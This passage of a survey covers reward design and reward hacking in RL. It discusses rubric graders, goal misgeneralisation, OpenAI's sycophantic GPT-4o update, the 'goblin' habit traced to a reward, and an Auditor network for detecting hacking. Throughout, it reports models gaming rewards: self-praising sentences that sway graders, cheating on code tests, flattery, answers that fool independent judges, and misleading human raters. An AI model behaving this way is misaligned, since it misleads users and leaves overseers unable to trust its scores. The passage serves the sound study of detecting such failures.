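Recent evidence from language models is mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents public tests to work towards and then ran hidden ones. Nearly all the models did well on the public tests, but the stronger models had a smaller gap between their public and hidden scores. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most of the five models it tested cheated more as the tasks became harder, which suggests that ability relative to the task matters. Both studies compare finished models that differ in many ways, whereas Pan and colleagues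 changed one thing at a time and trained directly on the faulty reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, declines to infer any general effect of model size from such comparisons.

### Policies too weak to compare rewards

A weak policy can hide a reward's strengths as well as its faults. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with a partly trained policy and makes an identical copy for each candidate reward, so that a lucky starting point can't favour one of them. It trains each copy briefly on its reward, then compares the copies using the same measure of success.

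The table shows which of three rewards, labelled here A, B and C, won most often on a task in which a simulated arm opens a cabinet. Bold marks a reliable result, meaning that the same reward won at least 75% of the repeats and had a clear lead.

| Updates before copying | 50 more updates | 100 more | 200 more | 400 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A | A | A | A |
| 1,000 | B | C | **C** | **C** |
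| 1,500 | **B** | **B** | C | **C** |
| 2,000 | B | B | C | C |

A designer who chose after 500 updates would have picked A, which didn't win any of the later comparisons. The early policy probably hadn't reached the situations where the rewards differ. Wu and colleagues conclude that comparisons become informative once the policy is competent enough, but after 1,500 updates the reliable winner was B or C depending on how long the copies trained, and after 2,000 updates no comparison was reliable.

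They also tried training briefly on an easier reward and then switching to one closer to the task. Over eight seeds, the best success score during training averaged 0.389 with the switch and 0.215 with the second reward throughout. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.305), since scores with the second reward alone ranged from 0 to 0.69. Adding the training time that the comparisons would have used raised the average for the second reward alone to 0.339. The switch looked more useful at the end of training, when the scores were 0.163 with the switch and about 0.02 for the second reward alone, regardless of the extra time.

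Wu and colleagues don't claim that a switch always helps. On a ball-balancing task, every schedule reached the maximum score, and on a cube-stacking task, none made progress. In both cases, the outputs gave no basis for choosing between the rewards.

In an output feedback loop, it therefore makes sense to compare rewards at several points in training, and to keep some outputs from a policy trained for longer than the designer plans. If the ranking of the rewards changes, the first comparison mostly measured which reward is easier to learn from.

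### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A correct reward doesn't rule out goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this as competently pursuing a goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations.

The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must reach a coin while avoiding monsters. The agent earns a reward only for getting the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. During training, running to the end had earned as much as going for the coin, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other.

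The success rate in the new levels can be misleading, because an agent running to the right will often touch the coin by accident. An agent trained by *CoinRun* (2023) got the coin in 59.13% of levels with the coin in a new place, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the trained agent could be mistaken for one that pursues the coin but isn't very good at reaching it.

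Suppose a language model sees the agent run past the coin and is given the reward code and told to fix the term responsible. It might add a penalty for reaching the end without the coin. In the training levels, the coin is always at the end, so the penalty never applies. Every training rollout gets the same reward as before, so the revised reward does no more than the old one to train the next policy to look for the coin. The loop could revise the reward many times in this way without progress.

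A designer can often tell whether the reward or the training conditions caused a failure by scoring the failed rollouts with the original reward. The agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, so the reward already treats this as a failure and the training levels are the more likely problem. Robometer gives a wrong-drawer rollout a high score, so the reward is at fault. The reward is also at fault when the robot in Inverse Reward Design crosses lava, because the written reward has no penalty for lava. This test requires rollouts from the new conditions, and it assumes that the judge knows they are failures.

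Changing the reward can still help if the training levels contain some relevant variation. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in or near the upper right corner during training but could be anywhere in the tests. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task and rollouts from the training mazes, and asked how the mouse might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, it answered that the mouse couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location.

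The model had therefore identified the problem before any output looked wrong, but the prompt had directed its attention to this type of failure. The model also suggested other flaws that the researchers didn't investigate, so the experiment doesn't measure how often its warnings are false alarms.

Nait El Barj and Sautory then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 compare pairs of these rollouts, and trained a reward model on its preferences. The mouse finished its training in the original mazes with this new reward. It did better in the tests in seven of the settings, which differed in the size of the area near the corner where the cheese could appear. When the cheese was always in the corner, the new reward didn't help, which is consistent with the argument about CoinRun.

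The researchers used a new reward because they assumed the designer couldn't change the training mazes. If the designer can, moving the cheese and keeping the reward is simpler. More varied training levels also made the CoinRun agent more likely to pursue the coin.

A few varied mazes may not be enough. If the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses very little average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on the mazes where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible one. A mouse that ignores the cheese does worst when the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more of those mazes until it learns to go to the cheese. This method leaves the reward unchanged, but the designer needs a maze generator that can move the cheese.

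## Revising rewards from the outputs of language models

When the policy is a language model, developers usually score its outputs in one of three ways. The first is a set of tests, which a program runs to check an answer. The second is a preference model, the reward model in RLHF, which learns from people's comparisons. The third is a rubric, a written list of criteria for one prompt, and a second language model, the grader, decides which criteria an answer meets. Tests are the most objective of the three. However, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that they need problems with known answers and often score only the final result.

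Each kind of reward has to be revised differently. If a program passes the tests without solving the problem, the developer can add a test. With a preference model, the developer has to collect new comparisons or change how much the model counts relative to other rewards. A rubric is the easiest to revise, because anyone can add a sentence to it. But each prompt has its own rubric, so fixing one doesn't change the thousands of others.

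### Adding criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) describes two answers to a prompt asking how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion, worth 9 points, is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Both answers meet it and score 9 out of 9, although one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an accurate but irrelevant detail about solubility in acid.

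The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and converts each score R_j into an advantage:

(R_j − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores.

Answers with positive advantages become more likely. If all the answers score the same, their advantages are zero and the rubric doesn't make any of them more likely. Suppose two answers both score 9/9, and the rubric then gains a criterion worth 3 points for leaving out irrelevant details. If only one answer meets it, the scores become 12/12 = 1 and 9/12 = 0.75, and the advantages become +1 and −1. With only these two answers, the advantages would be the same if the new criterion were worth 1 point or 20. Even a trivial criterion can therefore have a large effect on training when the answers tie on all the others.

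Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, looks for new criteria at every training step:

1. The current policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a control policy writes eight more. The control is either the model from before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. Another language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
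3. It turns the useful differences into weighted criteria. Its instructions are to base each one on something in the answers, and to look for what separates helpful answers from those that game the system.
4. A further step merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
5. The grader scores the current policy's answers on the old and new criteria together, and the policy trains on the result.

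This method changes the reward while one policy keeps training, whereas PCGRLLM trains a new policy after each revision. In the published algorithm, the new criteria apply only to the current step, so o3-mini has to identify the same problem again the next time the prompt comes up. It can also miss a fault that both answers share, because its task is to find differences between them. This seems more likely when the control is the previous step's policy, which behaves in nearly the same way.

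Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 1,500 general prompts with human-written rubrics. The table shows the results on separate prompts and on two benchmarks where a language model compares answers:

| Reward used in training | Human-written rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
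| Fixed human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Fixed rubrics plus criteria from the starting model's answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| OnlineRubrics, starting model as control | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous step as control | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

OnlineRubrics did better than fixed rubrics on every measure. But the method in the third row did about as well on the human-written rubrics, although o3-mini saw only single answers from the starting model and none from the policy in training, so most of the gain on that measure seems to come from having more criteria. OnlineRubrics had a clearer advantage on the two benchmarks, which could come from seeing the current policy's answers or from comparing answers in pairs.

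Response length also explains much of the gain in AlpacaEval win rate. Fixed rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points, but did not raise it once the scores were adjusted for length. The best OnlineRubrics result was 8.6 points above fixed rubrics before the adjustment and 2.4 points above after. In a separate experiment with expert-written science and maths rubrics, OnlineRubrics raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, from 36.2% to at most 38.1%.

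### Keeping the criteria that separate answers

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to search the web and write reports with citations. Before training, a language model searches for material on each question and writes a first set of criteria, which stay in place throughout. At every step, it reads the policy's reports and search results and adds more criteria, some of which carry over to later steps. Some of the added criteria reward useful information that a report has found, and others penalise bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to get a better citation score.

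To keep the list short, the system drops any added criterion on which all the reports score the same, and keeps those whose scores vary most. If four of eight reports copy passages, the scores for copying have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the criterion probably stays. If all eight copy, or none do, the standard deviation is 0 and the system drops the criterion. This doesn't change the advantages at that step, because the reports are tied on it. But if the policy later starts copying again, the language model has to detect the copying and write the criterion again.

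Without these evolving criteria, the average benchmark score was up to 2 points lower, and the gap grew during training. The initial web search also helped. After 500 steps with fixed criteria, the average was 56.7 when the language model had searched first and 55.6 when it had not. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward in training did not necessarily lead to higher benchmark scores.

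The model that writes the rubrics doesn't need to be stronger than the policy. When Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from, both wrote the rubrics and graded with them, 1,000 steps of training raised the average score from 53.9 to 58.3. With GPT-4.1 writing and GPT-4.1-mini grading, the average reached 59.6.

One successor, *EvoRubrics* (2026), trains the rubric writer alongside the policy and reports consistent gains over fixed and changing rubrics. Another, *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), starts improving the rubric writer only when the reward no longer separates good answers from bad ones. A third, *MetaRubric* (2026), uses the policy's errors to revise criteria but is designed to preserve the initial rubric's requirements. This precaution is sensible because a rubric that keeps changing in response to the policy could drift from what the designer wanted.

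### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for faults in the reward before the policy exploits them. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write an answer that meets every criterion in a rubric but is still bad. In their simplest example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

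The grader first confirms that the bad answer gets full marks, and a quality judge confirms that the defect is serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria are still there. This continues for up to seven rounds.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers for which the better one was known. Averaged over nine sets of pairs, their rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. Removing either part of the attack lowered accuracy, to 71.7% when the model looked for weaknesses without writing out an answer and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to cheat. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

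One weakness is that the same language model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If the model can't detect that a claim is false, it won't use the claim in an attack or flag it when judging.

### Is the rubric or the grader at fault?

A bad answer can get a high score because the rubric leaves something out or because the grader applies it wrongly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate these causes. They first regrade answers using the same rubric and three stronger language models, so any difference must come from the grader. They then use strong judges to compare answers without a rubric. If those judges disagree with strong judges that have the rubric, the rubric is probably at fault.

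The grader's mistakes are measured by the share of criteria it newly marks as met that all three stronger models mark as unmet. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

The most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion requires a drug and its dose, the grader might give full credit for the drug alone. These made up about a third of the 53,447 mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues classified. Both graders made each kind of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker grader made about seven times as many mistakes overall.

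The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. With the weak grader, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the score kept improving.

But a strong grader didn't solve the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grading errors, reports that judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this is because most criteria reward an answer for including something. If no criterion penalises false or irrelevant sentences, adding material may meet another criterion and won't lower the score.

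They also suggest a cheaper check that needs no stronger judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models' scores peaked. A developer can use this check to decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal a requirement that the rubric leaves out, because it compares the policy only with its own behaviour under that rubric.

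### Answers that appeal to the judge

Text can mislead a judge by accident, as a game level can, but it can also contain claims about its own quality. Rezaei and colleagues cite a policy that learned to include sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often led the grader to rate the advice as relevant.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by adding a known bias to a grader. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the reward

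J + 0.5b,

where J is the ordinary grader's score, and b is 1 if the answer has a particular feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. Because the researchers recorded J separately, they could see when the policy started to gain reward from the feature without improving its answers.

This happened in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. It began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to begin earlier when the feature was already more common in good answers. In the other two combinations, the policy never learned to exploit the bias, probably because it rarely produced the feature initially.

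The policy that learned to praise itself on one dataset scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bias. But on Arena-Hard, where another language model judges the answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. A developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have chosen the wrong policy. Wang and colleagues suspect that its judge also gives higher scores to some of the features these policies learned.

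Researchers often check for this problem by scoring the policy with a stronger judge that wasn't used in training. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which that check failed. Policies exploited graders that didn't reason before scoring, whatever their size. When the grader did reason, the policy learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge, and it reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. A rising score from an independent judge is therefore weak evidence that the policy has improved if the same answers can fool both it and the grader.

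People can be misled too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported that training on human feedback made language models better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

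OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals for things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

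This can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the reward, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights.

The checks before release produced conflicting evidence:

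| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic evaluations | Generally good, but none of those used to approve a release tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style |

OpenAI went ahead because the results from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was not an independent check on the new reward, because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and a model trained to earn thumbs-ups would be expected to do well on these. The experts were the only judges who noticed a problem, but they hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy and had no measurement to weigh against the positive user results.

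OpenAI completed the release by Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. Its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Most of the remedies OpenAI announced changed how it approves releases. It added sycophancy to its evaluations, committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the user trial looks good, and planned to give more weight to hands-on testing. It did not announce a corrected reward. The outputs had shown that something was wrong, but a week later OpenAI was still working out how much each change to the model had contributed.

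### Tracing goblins to a reward

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a stranger habit to a specific reward. The company's models had started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. A single mention was harmless, so someone reading one answer would have had no reason to complain.

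The first clue was that most mentions of goblins came from one of the personalities ChatGPT offered users. The "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, which could explain some of the mentions but not why they were becoming more frequent from one model to the next.

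OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers from reinforcement-learning training. For the same task, Codex compared how each reward signal had scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" and answers with neither word. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. It doesn't show that the word itself raised the reward, because answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again would show how much the word itself contributes.

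The developers had applied this reward only with the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because it reused the model's answers as examples in later training, and it found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5. Removing the reward would therefore not have been enough, so OpenAI also filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

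This is good evidence that developers can use outputs to find a fault in a reward, although they needed access to the training answers and the separate reward signals. It also helped that they could search for a word, which is much easier to count than flattery would be.

Wang and colleagues built an agent to do this kind of review without being told the fault in advance. It reads the prompts, answers and scores logged at each training step and tries to identify when reward hacking began. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an auditing agent of this kind, with no information about the judge, flagged all six hacked runs in a set of experiments. A developer would also need to know how often it flags normal runs.

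### Training an auditor

The researchers behind *IR³* have also tried to detect reward hacking from inside the reward model, without relying on how the text reads. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two networks against each other. The Hacker is a language model that tries to earn a high score from a fixed reward model. The Auditor is a small network that receives the reward model's internal activations for an answer and estimates the probability, A, that the answer is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward is

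R + λ log A,

with a further penalty for straying too far from its starting point. R is the reward model's score, and λ sets how much the Hacker gains by avoiding detection.

The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. The good ones are answers that people preferred. The bad ones come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's answers may deserve their high scores, so the method selects the suspicious ones. For each prompt, it finds the direction in the reward model's activations that leads from the answer people rejected to the one they preferred. It then gives each Hacker answer the score

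S = (1 − C)G.

C is the cosine similarity between the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer. G is the amount by which the Hacker's reward exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected answers. If the rejected answer scores 0.4, the preferred one 0.8 and the Hacker's 1.0, then G = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred answer does, with C = 0.9, S is only 0.05. If C is 0.1, S is 0.45, and the answer is more likely to be used as an example of hacking.

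After this contest, a new policy trains on the reward

R × A^γ,

where γ sets the strength of the correction. In a test on answers with high rewards, the Auditor gave good answers an average of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps about 79% of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps about 4%. The formula needs positive rewards. If an exploit had a reward of −2, multiplying it by 0.04 would bring it close to zero, which is an improvement for the policy.

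The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three models that Beigi and colleagues tested. "Retrained reward model" means that they used the Hacker's answers to improve the reward model and left out the Auditor.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on code tests | Code that passes hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
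| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| With the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor nearly eliminated the increase in sycophancy while keeping most of the gain in helpfulness. The comparison with the retrained reward model suggests that the Auditor added something beyond the Hacker's examples. Cheating on code fell by about two-thirds compared with ordinary RLHF, but it was still nearly five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

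Beigi and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to read the high-reward answers and judge them. It gave good answers an average score of 0.78 and exploits 0.34, a smaller gap than the Auditor's. This supports the idea that the reward model's activations contain information that is hard to get from reading the answer. But GPT-4 is an old model, and the Auditor had trained on similar examples, so a current model given some examples might do much better.

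An Auditor trained on one kind of hacking was only partly useful for detecting others. Auditors for sycophancy and long-windedness detected each other's exploits fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. When either the training or the test involved cheating on code, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, not much better than chance. Hacking spread from one kind to another more easily than detection did. A Hacker trained only to cheat on code also became more sycophantic, with the rate of sycophancy rising from 36.2% to 58.7%.

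The method also needs access to the reward model's internals, and the reward model has to stay fixed during training. A more basic limitation is that the Auditor learns what a good answer is from people's preferences. If people prefer flattering answers, as ChatGPT's users may have done, the Auditor can learn to accept flattery. Beigi and colleagues reduce this risk by checking the preferred answers against a separate measure of success for each task, but that requires a measure of the fault the developer is trying to find.
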